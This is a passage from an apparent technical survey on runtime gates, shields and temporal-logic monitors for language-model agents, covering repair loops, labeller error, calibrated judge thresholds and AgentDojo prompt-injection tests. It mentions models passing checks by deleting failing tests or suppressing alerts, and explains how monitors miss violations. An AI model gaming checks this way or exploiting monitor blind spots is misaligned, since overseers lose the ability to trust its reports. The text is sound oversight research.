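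A shield is a gate that a program computes in advance to avoid such situations. The computation, called shield synthesis, treats the rules as a game between the gate and everything outside its control:

1. Translate the rules into a deterministic automaton. Here it has three states: *clear*, *due* after a payment, and *failed* after a broken rule.
2. Mark *failed* as lost.
3. Mark any other state as lost if some outside event leaves the gate with only choices that lead to lost states. In *due*, an invalid candidate is such an event.
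4. Repeat the previous step until it marks no new states. The state *clear* stays unmarked, because the gate can always decline to pay.
5. In each unmarked state, allow only the choices that cannot lead to a lost state.

If the starting state is a losing one, no gate can guarantee that the rules will be followed, and the designer finds this out before deployment. This result depends on the model of the outside world. Ray, who counts his own gate as a shield, points out that shields assume a finite model and a reliable way to check the current state.

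In this example, the shield never allows a payment. It is sound but not transparent, since it also blocks payments that a valid reply would have followed. The designer can fix this by having the assistant write the receipt before the payment and storing the receipt once it passes the check. The gate can then send the stored receipt even if the model's next candidate fails. As a result, whenever a checked receipt is in storage, *due* is no longer lost and the shield allows the payment.

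## Can a gate guarantee that a repair will finish?

A gate can guarantee that it will stop trying to repair a reply, but not that the model will ever write a replacement that passes the check. The repair-completion rule, G(*repair* → F *repaired*), therefore depends on the assumption that the model eventually writes one.

In the game that produces a shield, the gate doesn't control the model's candidates, and they could all fail. The gate may reword the prompt, add the reason for the last rejection or switch to another model, but each of these only produces another candidate, which may also fail. The gate therefore has no strategy that guarantees that the repair will finish.

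The shop could avoid depending on the model by storing a harmless reply in advance, such as "I can't answer that here. Please call the shop." If the gate sends this reply after a failed repair and counts it as a replacement, the gate satisfies the formula. But the stored reply has to be valid whatever came before it, so it can't mention the customer's order, and the customer still doesn't know about the refund. From here on, a repair counts as successful only if the model's own replacement passes.

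### Fairness

A fairness assumption excludes infinite runs in which something keeps getting a chance to happen but never does. For repairs, it can take this form:

G F *repair* → G F *repaired*

If repairs start again and again forever, replacements also pass again and again. The gate's part is to keep trying until one does:

G(*repair* → (F *repaired* ∨ X F *repair*))

Together these two formulas imply repair completion. Suppose a repair starts at step i and no replacement passes from then on.

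1. By the gate's rule, another repair starts after step i, then another after that, and so on forever.
2. By the fairness assumption, replacements then pass infinitely often.
3. This contradicts the supposition that none passes after step i.

A programmer can prove the gate's rule from its code if every call to the model returns or times out. The code is not enough to prove the fairness assumption, which is itself a liveness property and so cannot be refuted from a log during the run.

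The fairness that computer scientists usually assume of programs is too weak to guarantee that a repair will finish. Under weak fairness, a process that is continuously able to take a step eventually takes one. This ensures that the gate calls the model again, but places no condition on the model's answer.

A fairness assumption also doesn't help a gate with a retry limit. If the gate gives up after three attempts and the run contains no other repairs, then only finitely many repairs start, and the assumption holds trivially even if all three attempts failed. The shop needs to know how likely each attempt is to succeed.

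### Probability

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.936. With six attempts, the probability of at least one success is above 0.99. With unlimited attempts, the repair eventually succeeds with probability 1. This is slightly weaker than satisfying the formula on every trace, because a trace of endless failures is still possible, although its probability is zero.

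The figure of 0.936 assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model fixes 60% of cases at the first attempt and can never fix the other 40%. The success rate is still 0.6 after one attempt, but it stays at 0.6 after three attempts or any larger number.

To allow for such dependence, let pᵢ be the probability that attempt i succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is

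(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Because 1 − p is at most e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). If the sum of the pᵢ grows without limit, the product goes to zero and the repair succeeds with probability 1. The sum grows without limit if every attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of success, however small. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the product stays above some positive number, and the repair may never succeed.

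For example, let pᵢ = 1/(i+1)², so that the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that attempt i fails is then i(i+2)/(i+1)². When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the factors cancel, leaving

(n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

as the probability that the first n attempts all fail. This is 3/4 after one attempt and 5/8 after three, and it approaches 1/2. With probability one half, the repair never succeeds, even if the gate never gives up.

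The table gives the probability of success within a given number of attempts.

| Chance at attempt i | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, independent | 0.600 | 0.936 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 60% of cases fixed at once, the rest never | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1/(i+1) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 1/(i+1)² | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.455 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

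If attempt i has a 1/(i+1) chance of success, the repair eventually succeeds with probability 1, but the average number of attempts is infinite. A guarantee of eventual success can therefore be true and still be useless to a waiting customer.

The chance that a retry succeeds probably falls as failures accumulate. The model may copy mistakes from its failed drafts if they stay in the prompt. Even if each case's chance stays constant, the easy cases succeed early, so those left after several failures are mostly hard.

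### A loop that must end

Let *ended* be true when the gate leaves the repair loop, either because a replacement has passed or because the gate has given up. Then

G(*repair* → F *ended*)

says that the loop ends, while G(*repair* → F *repaired*) says that the repair succeeds. A retry limit and a timeout on each call to the model are enough for the first formula, whatever the model writes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-SQLFix*, prove a bound of this kind for a system that repairs database queries written by language models in the query language SQL. A program first examines the query without running it and lists its violations, such as a reference to a column that doesn't exist. The model then proposes a corrected query. The system accepts the proposal only if it meets three conditions:

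- it has fewer violations than the current query;
- it brings back no violation that an earlier repair removed;
- it changes only the parts of the query that the permitted repairs may touch.

Otherwise the system rejects the proposal and asks again, up to a fixed number of tries for each accepted version of the query. If the tries run out, it returns the last accepted version.

The number of violations is a whole number that falls with every accepted repair and can't go below zero, so it can serve as the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs. A query that starts with v violations can have at most v accepted repairs. With k tries per version, the system makes at most v × k calls to the model.

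With 4 violations and 3 tries per repair, the loop accepts at most 4 repairs and makes at most 12 calls. It can use all 12 and still fail. If only calls 3, 6 and 9 of the first 11 succeed, and each removes one violation, the twelfth call determines whether the final query has one violation or none. If the first three calls all fail, the loop ends with all 4 violations remaining.

The bound depends on both the falling count and the retry limit. Without the falling count, the system could forever accept proposals that fix nothing, since they would bring back no old violation and touch no forbidden part of the query. The system could also reject proposals forever if there were no retry limit. Guo and colleagues call the result bounded halting and state that it does not guarantee a successful repair.

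The experiments allowed five tries per version. They started with queries that two existing systems, using a model with 7 billion parameters, had generated for 1,534 questions about databases, and measured how many still failed to run after repair.

| Source of the queries | Failing before repair | After repair from database error messages | After repair by the system of Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
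| TA-SQL | 306 | 72 | 16 |
| Gen-SQL | 340 | 84 | 44 |

The system repaired about 95% of the failing TA-SQL queries and 87% of the failing Gen-SQL queries, compared with about 76% and 75% for repair from error messages. With a 32-billion-parameter model, only 7 TA-SQL queries still failed. Guo and colleagues also report that the retry limit ended nine repairs before they were complete.

The TA-SQL repairs took 1.18 rounds on average, which would correspond to a success chance of about 0.85 per round. If that chance had applied independently in each round for every query, fewer than one query in 10,000 would have failed five times in a row, and probably none of the 306 would have remained unrepaired. The 16 that did remain were different from the rest. Guo and colleagues estimate that 6 to 8 needed SQL constructs that the system doesn't handle, 3 or 4 had faults that no rule covered, and in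 another 4 to 6 the model kept proposing changes that the system had to reject. More rounds would not have helped with the first two groups.

"Repaired" in these figures means that the query runs. Although 290 more queries ran, the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 45.9% to 52.9%, or by about 107 questions, so most of the repaired queries still gave a wrong answer. For the shop, *repaired* likewise means only that a replacement has passed the check.

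### Repairs that remove the evidence

A model can remove an error without solving the problem. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user asks for the district of the account behind order 33333. The model corrects a faulty table reference but drops the condition that selects the order, so the new query runs without an error and returns the district of every account. The system rejects this repair because no permitted repair removes that condition. With the checks on accepted repairs, 16 of the TA-SQL queries still failed, compared with 25 without them, so the checks do more than limit the number of calls.

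In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng (2026) apply a similar rule to workflows that language models plan and revise. A proposed repair has to pass the same admission check as any other action before it takes effect. The check admits a repair only if it can confirm that the original problem is solved or that the evidence of the problem remains in force and open to inspection. If it can confirm neither, the repair has to be rejected or escalated. A model therefore can't get a repair admitted by deleting the failing test or suppressing the alert that prompted it.

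Chang and Geng's repair loop ends within K rounds or returns the workflow to its last safe state. If another failure occurs during a repair, the loop restarts with all the unsolved problems together, so F failures allow at most F × K rounds. This bound is finite only if the failures eventually stop. Similarly, a shop that resets its retry count whenever the customer sends a new message would have a finite limit on retries only if the messages stopped. Chang and Geng state that they prove neither convergence nor unlimited liveness.

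In a small test, four language models submitted 40 proposals while a workflow was already running. The check admitted 24 and rejected 16, and none of the admitted proposals broke the declared constraints. The admission rate was 0.6, but this doesn't imply a 0.936 chance that at least one of three attempts is admitted, because the rejected cases may be harder than average.

### An exit from every halt

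If a repair fails, the gate may halt and wait for someone to decide what happens next. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) studies halts that an agent may not lift by itself. A recovery routine first makes a limited number of attempts to get the agent running again. If they fail, the system compiles a record of the evidence, and a registered person decides whether to resume, deny the action or recalibrate the system. The person signs the decision with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have.

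Fernandez's main theorem is that every halt ends in one of these two ways. As a formula, it would read

G(*halted* → F(*recovered* ∨ *signed*))

where *recovered* means that the recovery routine has succeeded and *signed* means that a person has signed a decision. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, there were 3,812 halts. The recovery routine resolved 2,012 of them, signed decisions resolved the other 1,800, and none stayed open.

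The simulation used a mock language model, and a program with fixed thresholds made the decisions in the name of a single registered person. It is therefore good evidence that the software sends every halt to one of the two exits. It did not test whether people would respond, because the simulated signer was always available. A real signer would have had to make roughly one decision every six steps.

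The proof has the same limit. Fernandez proves that the system can assemble the evidence in finite time, but he assumes that someone then signs, and he excludes cases where the signing device can't be reached. The shop likewise has to assume that a member of staff eventually takes the case, which no gate can enforce.

Proving that an exit exists also does little to show that the exit is a good one. Under the first set of thresholds, all 1,800 signed decisions were to resume. Under a stricter set, the same cases produced 1,037 decisions to resume, 727 to deny and 36 to recalibrate. The theorem holds in both runs, but if each case had one right answer, at least one of the two policies must have decided hundreds of cases wrongly. A signature shows who made a decision, and Fernandez notes that a malicious decision with a valid signature passes every check.

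Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one person to misuse the exit, but then several people have to respond. If two people each independently respond in time with probability 0.9, both do so with probability 0.81.

### Whether to check liveness at all

Two recent systems use model checking on procedures that language models write for agents. One leaves liveness out and the other includes it.

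*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks how agents coordinate when they share resources and exchange messages. A language model writes the coordination protocol, and a model checker searches it for faults. If the checker finds a fault, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to it, and the language model revises the protocol. The checks cover safety properties, including that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time and that the agents never reach a deadlock, in which none of them can act.

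Xia and colleagues don't check liveness because some endless loops are legitimate, such as a reviewer repeatedly rejecting a draft. The model checker covers every possible path, including the one where the reviewer rejects every version. A rule that the draft is eventually accepted would therefore fail, and the system would reject a protocol that works as intended. The protocols assume weak fairness, which guarantees that the reviewer keeps reviewing but not that it ever accepts a draft.

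All 48 protocols in the benchmark eventually passed the safety checks, 30 at the first attempt and 18 after one to four revisions. Several faults came from retries. In six cases, a coordinating agent finished and stopped while another agent was still retrying a failed step, so nothing was left to receive the result. The checker caught these because they end in deadlock.

The protocols also helped when agents followed them. In a comparison on 15 tasks, 14.1% of runs with verified protocols ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 31.1% of runs with unverified ones. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress, as in an endless repair loop. Xia and colleagues report deadlock and livelock as one figure, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining failures a liveness check could have addressed.

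Their experiments also illustrate how strict safety can leave objectives unmet. Across 3,456 runs, they compared four ways of running the agents. With the stronger of two models, a mediator that handled all locks and messages itself had the lowest rate of deadlock and livelock, at 4.5%, but only 44.7% of its runs met every objective. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. With the same model, a lighter monitor that rejected only operations outside the protocol's declared channels and resources had a deadlock and livelock rate of 8.8%, and 81.5% of its runs met every objective.

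Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check liveness on an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. They build on CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, which is an attack that hides instructions in the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model writes the plan as a short program, and the system checks each tool call as it happens. A check on single calls can't detect that a required call never comes. One of their rules for a security team is that every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated:

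AG(*ticket* → AF(*resolve* ∨ *escalate*))

This formula is in CTL, a relative of LTL in which AG and AF mean "always" and "eventually" on every path. Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples. They translate the plan into a finite-state machine and give it to a model checker. If a rule fails, the language model gets a description of the failing path and revises the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the repair budget runs out. The agent has not called any tools at that point, so there is nothing to undo.

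They wrote seven unsafe versions of a security plan, two of which broke liveness rules. Their system caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That comparison favours their system because they chose rules that CaMeL can't express. In a further test, they extracted rules from written instructions for 20 cases, and the system blocked all 20 bad plans and passed all 20 good ones. Only two of those cases tested liveness. On a standard benchmark, their system and CaMeL agreed on 59 of 75 plans, but that test covered rules about where data comes from, not liveness.

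The guarantee covers the plan, not its results. The model checker treats each tool as a black box, so it can confirm that the plan calls the tool for resolving a ticket, but not that the call succeeds. The finite-state machine also lets every loop continue or exit at each round, which creates a path that never leaves the loop. Unless the checker assumes that loops end, any rule that requires something to happen after a loop will fail. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans.

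The two choices are compatible because the loops are different. CaMeL's restricted language excludes open-ended loops, so it is reasonable to assume that a loop over a list of alerts will end when the list does. A reviewer's loop ends only when the reviewer is satisfied, and the protocol does not ensure that this will happen.

The shop's repair loop ends when the retry counter runs out. A model checker can confirm this even if its model allows every candidate to fail, so it is worth checking before deployment that every repair eventually ends, G(*repair* → F *ended*). Checking that every repair eventually succeeds, G(*repair* → F *repaired*), would return the path on which every attempt fails as a counterexample, and no change to the gate's code would remove that path.

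## What is the guarantee worth when the text is labelled wrongly?

The proofs so far are about the labels in a trace, not the text that the customer reads. Suppose the assistant writes "You'll have the €40 back on your card by Friday" before the order system has confirmed the order, and the labeller wrongly leaves *promise* false. The trace then satisfies ¬*promise* W *verified*, so the gate releases the reply. The customer receives a promise that the shop wanted to prevent, even though the gate has worked as proved.

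### A proof that assumes a perfect labeller

Alamdari and colleagues assume correct labels in the soundness theorem for their progression-based monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). They call a labeller perfect if it never assigns a false proposition or omits a relevant true one. With a perfect labeller, every final verdict TRAC reports, "violated" or "satisfied", is correct.

The theorem doesn't cover a labeller that is right 99% of the time, because a single wrong label can reverse a verdict. If the labeller sets *promise* at step 0 of the seven-step run, where the assistant only asks for an order number, the verdict on the promise rule is "violated" from then on, although the assistant has done nothing wrong.

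Some rules don't depend on a fallible labeller. Ray's daily cap on transfers can be enforced exactly, because a program can read the amount and the recipient directly from a transfer request. He offers only statistical guarantees for a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, because whether an email contains personal data is a matter of judgement. The shop's promise rule has one proposition that a program can read directly and one that requires judgement.

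### How far one wrong label reaches

The damage from a wrong label depends on the formula.

| Rule | Wrong label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| G(*deliver* → *valid*) | *valid* is true of a bad reply | one bad reply goes out |
| ¬*promise* W *verified* | *promise* is false of a promise | one premature promise goes out |
| ¬*promise* W *verified* | *verified* is true too early | the gate stops checking promises for the rest of the run |
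| ¬*promise* W *verified* | *verified* is false when the order system confirms | the gate blocks every promise until another confirmation |
| G(*violation* → X *halted*), with a permanent halt | *violation* is true of a good reply | the run ends |
| G(*repair* → F *repaired*) | *repaired* is true of a failed repair | the monitor treats every open repair as finished |

A labelling error under an invariant affects only one step, because the gate stores nothing between steps. Under the other rules, an error can change the gate's stored state and so affect every later step. The shop should therefore take *verified* from the order system's response, not from a model that reads the conversation.

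TRAC's log helps trace such errors. Whenever the residual formula changes, the monitor saves the step's text, its labels and the new formula. A reviewer who doubts a verdict can find the label that caused it and check that label against the text.

Because a final verdict never changes, one false alarm would also prevent the monitor from detecting any later violation of the same rule. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a version that restarts the formula after each final verdict, whether "satisfied" or "violated". Restarting after "satisfied" causes a problem for the shop's promise rule. In the seven-step run, *verified* is true only at step 3. The verdict there is "satisfied", so the formula restarts and the monitor treats the legitimate promise at step 4 as a violation. The shop can avoid this by restarting only after violations, or by keeping *verified* true at every step after the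 confirmation.

### How errors add up over a run

A low error rate per step can still be a high error rate per run. Suppose that each candidate violates the policy with probability q, that the labeller misses a violation with probability β, and that the steps are independent. Each step then releases a violation with probability qβ. Ray gives the probability that a run of H steps releases at least one:

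1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If 10% of candidates violate the policy and the labeller misses 5% of violations, a run of 50 steps releases at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.995^50, or about 0.22.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the labeller wrongly flags 2% of compliant candidates and every flag halts the run permanently, the gate stops a fully compliant run of 50 steps with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64.

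| Steps in the run | A gate that only blocks releases at least one violation | A gate that halts permanently stops a compliant run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

A permanent halt reduces misses because the run ends at the first violation the labeller catches. A violation is released only if the labeller misses the first one, which has a probability of at most 0.05 however long the run is. But the halt also ends most compliant 50-step conversations early. Keeping that share to 5% or less would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

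A milder response makes the same labeller more usable. If the gate blocks each flagged candidate and asks for a replacement, a compliant run of 50 steps has one unnecessary block on average. The shop could reserve the permanent halt for two flags in a row:

G((*violation* ∧ X *violation*) → X X *halted*)

If the labeller's errors are independent, this rule would stop only about 2% of compliant 50-step runs. But it also lets the model generate a replacement after a real violation. The errors may also not be independent, because the labeller will probably flag the replacement too if it repeats the phrase that caused the first false alarm.

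The other figures also depend on independence. Without it, the same error rates per step could put the 0.22 anywhere from 0.005 to 0.25, and the 0.64 anywhere from 0.02 to 1. A labeller that always misreads one customer's way of writing concentrates its errors in a few runs, so fewer runs are affected but those runs are much worse. The shop should measure errors over whole conversations as well as single replies.

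### Language models as judges and as labellers

A shop could skip the formula and ask a language model to read the whole log and report violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC, using a language model only to label the steps. They had several language-model agents carry out tasks in three simulated environments, then audited the logs:

- a logistics problem in which a truck delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, for example that package 2 must arrive before package 1;
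- a text-based cooking game with four rules, for example that the agent must examine an item at the step after taking it;
- a science simulation with five rules, for example that the agent must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

They tested four methods, with 40 runs for each:

1. A model judges the log from the written rules.
2. The model also gets examples of compliance and violation.
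3. The model gets the examples and the correct labels for every step.
4. A model labels each step, and TRAC applies the formulas.

Each method was scored by F1, which combines the share of reported results that are correct with the share of actual results that the method finds. TRAC scored highest throughout, and even with a small model as labeller it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably improve their scores. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges have difficulty reasoning about the order of events, not only recognising them.

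The comparison somewhat favours TRAC over the judges. The reference verdicts came from TRAC itself with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through wrong labels. A judge could also lose points by following the written rule where the monitor departs from it. Suppose an agent loads the same package three times under a rule that allows one loading. The second loading breaks the rule and restarts the formula, so the monitor treats the third as a first loading. A judge that reports the third as another violation applies the written rule correctly but is marked wrong.

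The study also measured how often each model labelled individual propositions correctly.

| Labeller | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the truck problem, the smallest and largest models are almost equally accurate, and both fall well below the accuracy the theorem assumes. This suggests that their errors share a cause that a stronger model wouldn't remove. One possible cause is that some rules depend on which areas of the truck are free, which can't be determined from the text of a single action.

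Accuracy is also a poor measure of misses when violations are rare. If 2% of replies contain a promise, a labeller that never sets *promise* is 98% accurate and misses every one. The shop needs separate figures for missed promises and false alarms.

### Longer gaps, more rules

In a further experiment, Alamdari and colleagues removed the labelling problem by generating artificial traces. Each step was a sentence naming an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, chosen at random so that a model couldn't predict the next step. The models had to decide whether a whole trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

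The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which requires event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree of 16 alternative event sequences, all ending in the same event. The researchers varied one quantity at a time.

| What they varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to guessing; the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models also got worse, and smaller ones fell to guessing |
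| Number of rules judged at once, from 1 to 20 | smaller models got notably worse | the strongest models also got worse |
| Number of objects described at each step | smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models also got worse |

They also tried describing rules informally, precisely, and precisely with the LTL formula added. None of these reliably helped across models and rules.

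The traces got longer as the gap grew, so the first row doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of length. Neither affects a monitor, which only has to record whether A has occurred. TRAC therefore makes no mistakes on these traces when the labels are correct, so the researchers didn't run it on them.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and had no external tools for temporal reasoning, so newer judges may well do better on the same traces. The argument for dividing the work would still hold, because a monitor takes little compute and a designer can prove that it follows the formula.

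### Acting on a predicted violation

TRAC can also intervene before a violation. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the model, checks them against the rules, and estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, one of three interventions follows:

- *resampling* generates five candidates and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations;
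- *injection* adds the residual formula to the prompt in plain language and tells the model to comply;
- *switching* takes the next action from the same model under a different prompt, which gives it the rules but not the task.

The agents delivered five packages, cooked a meal or mixed paint. Each method had 40 runs in each environment. The agents saw the rules at every step and still broke some of them. For every model in every environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate, and Alamdari and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

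That result is weaker than it may sound. If the interventions had no effect, the baseline and the three interventions would be equally likely to have the lowest rate, so at least one intervention would beat the baseline in three pairings out of four. The evidence for an effect is that the improvement appeared in every pairing, but this doesn't show that any one intervention always works.

The interventions also make violations less likely but don't rule them out. The best of five candidates may still break a rule, and a model that gets a reminder may ignore it. To provide a guarantee, a gate still has to check the replacement before releasing it. Predictions are more useful in cases like the one in the section on shields, where a payment breaks no rule itself but may leave the gate with no compliant next step.

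### Misses against false blocks

Many labellers produce a score, and the gate blocks a candidate if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Suppose a labeller's scores for *promise* are distributed as follows.

| Score | Replies without a promise | Replies with a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| High | 5% | 80% |

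In a conversation where promises are still forbidden, blocking only high-scoring replies misses 20% of promises and blocks 5% of other replies. Blocking medium-scoring replies as well misses 5% of promises and blocks 20% of other replies. If the shop can miss at most 10% of promises, any rule based on this score alone must block at least 15% of other replies. The shop can reach that minimum by blocking every high-scoring reply and a random two-thirds of the medium-scoring ones.

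Ray states the general result using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. For any information available before the decision and any limit on misses, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks. The best rule ranks candidates by how much more likely their evidence is among violations than among compliant candidates, blocks those at the top, and randomises at the cutoff where necessary. Prompts, ensembles and other additions that use the same information can bring a poor labeller closer to this lowest rate, but they can't go below it.

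New information can lower the limit. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark. The calls in each pair were identical, but one was instructed by the user and the other by a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that saw only the call would do no better than chance, or 0.5. When the source of the instruction was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs, for a result of 0.967 with ties counted as half. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the extra information. One with 3 billion parameters reached 0.561, and one with 0.5 billion stayed at 0.5.

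Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily improve the gate. If two judges each miss 5% of violations and the gate blocks whatever either one flags, the gate misses 0.25% of violations when the judges' errors are independent and 5% when they miss the same cases. If each judge also wrongly flags 2% of compliant candidates, the gate wrongly blocks between 2% and 4% of them, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

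### A calibrated threshold

Even without knowing the distribution of scores, the shop can choose a threshold that limits the risk. Let δ be the highest acceptable probability that a run of H steps releases a violation. Ray's method, which belongs to a family called conformal risk control, works as follows:

1. Collect n examples of real violations and have the labeller score them.
2. Compute k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
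3. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, or block everything if k is 0.

A new violation is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of scores. It gets through only if it scores below the threshold, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1) ≤ δ/H. Adding up this risk over H steps gives at most δ, whether or not the errors are independent.

The method requires new violations to resemble the collected ones closely enough that nobody could tell from their scores which came first. A new model, a new product range or a changed policy can break this assumption. Manipulated input can also raise the miss rate above the rate measured on ordinary examples. The limit is an average over all the samples the shop might have collected, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold whose risk is above the limit.

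To avoid blocking everything at δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 violations for a single step and 999 for runs of 50 steps. Ray's alternative is to calibrate on whole runs, which removes the factor H and could work with as few as 19 runs if the collected runs resemble future ones.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were legitimate user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. He repeatedly split the examples in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. At a risk target of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything because there was too little data, not because the judges were poor. Setting a threshold for that target requires at least 19 violations, and half of 35 is fewer than that.

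With a looser target of 10%, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range reached 26.4%, so the test didn't confirm that the true rate was below 20%. Across all judges and four targets, 24 of the 92 combinations blocked everything, and only 26 of the others had an upper bound on misses within the target.

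These judges received single instructions without the conversation, so the figures may not apply to a gate that receives the full history. Error rates also vary considerably with the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a widely available content-safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations in Ray's own set of 60 tool calls but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. The shop therefore can't assume that a labeller will be as accurate on refund promises as it was in published tests.

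### When blocking changes what the model does next

The trade-off between misses and false blocks applies to a single decision, but in a real run, a block changes what the model generates next. Ray proves that logs from runs without a gate, even combined with the judge's error rates, may not be enough to predict how much is lost by adding a gate.

His proof compares two systems with two steps each, using a judge that always gives the same score. In both, the first proposal violates the policy with probability, say, 0.1. If the gate allows it, the second proposal is always compliant, so the systems produce the same logs without a gate. If the gate blocks it, system A's second proposal is always compliant, while system B's is a violation with probability 0.5. A gate that must never release a violation has to block every first proposal in both systems, and the second proposal in B as well. It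 therefore blocks an average of 0.9 compliant proposals per run in A and 1.4 in B. This difference appears only when the systems run with a gate.

Repair has the same structure, since each block leads to a new candidate, and remembering earlier scores can help the gate judge that candidate. In another of Ray's two-step models, the follow-up's score is constant, but the follow-up is a violation with probability 0.6 if the blocked proposal had a high score and 0.02 if it had a low one. With the risk limited to 5%, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.551 compliant proposals per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.863, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.137.

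Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo with and without gates, for 949 episodes in each condition. In every episode, an attacker tried to make the agent carry out a harmful task alongside the user's own.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

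The 3-billion-parameter judge greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, by far more than chance would explain. The other gate's effect was not statistically significant. The gates used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller judges are better.

In a separate set of 389 paired episodes, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate, after it blocked the agent and the agent took a different course. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Counting only blocked attacks would have missed the attacks that succeeded only with a gate.

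In the full test, the stricter gate prevented a net 41 attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about 70. About 57 of those lost tasks were in a group of 560 office-work episodes in which no attack had succeeded even without a gate. In that group, the gate blocked 85% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

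## Does the formula say what the written policy says?

Somebody has to translate a policy written in ordinary language into the gate's formulas. If a formula doesn't match the policy, accurate labels and a flawless monitor only make the gate enforce the wrong rule more reliably.

Suppose the shop's policy contains the sentence "After a violation, deliver nothing until the reply is repaired." A designer could plausibly write any of these formulas:

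G(*violation* → (¬*deliver* U *repaired*))

G(*violation* → (¬*deliver* W *repaired*))

*violation* → (¬*deliver* W *repaired*)

The version with U requires a successful repair after every violation, which the sentence does not require. The version with W allows the gate to output nothing forever. The version without G applies only at step 0, so it places no condition on later violations.

Each formula implies the one below it, so two traces are enough to distinguish all three. In the first, a candidate fails at step 0, the customer leaves and nothing else happens. In the second, a valid reply goes out at step 0, a candidate fails at step 1, and the gate delivers a different reply at step 2 without any repair.

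| Formula | Abandoned repair | Delivery without repair |
|---|---|---|
| G(*violation* → (¬*deliver* U *repaired*)) | fails | fails |
| G(*violation* → (¬*deliver* W *repaired*)) | holds | fails |
| *violation* → (¬*deliver* W *repaired*) | holds | holds |

In everyday English, "until" usually means W, as it does in the shop's promise rule. Alamdari and colleagues give a similar business rule, "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed". A shop that never receives payment and never ships the product still obeys this rule.

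The policy sentence is also vague about timing. The formulas above forbid delivery starting at the step where the violation occurs, but "after" could mean starting at the next step, which would need the X (next) operator. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with "After p, always q", which can mean G(p → G q) or G(p → X G q). Both are valid translations, so the policy's author has to choose between them.

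### How people misread LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out, even though much of the audience knew some LTL. They first collected questions from 90 students, then tested 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

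| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
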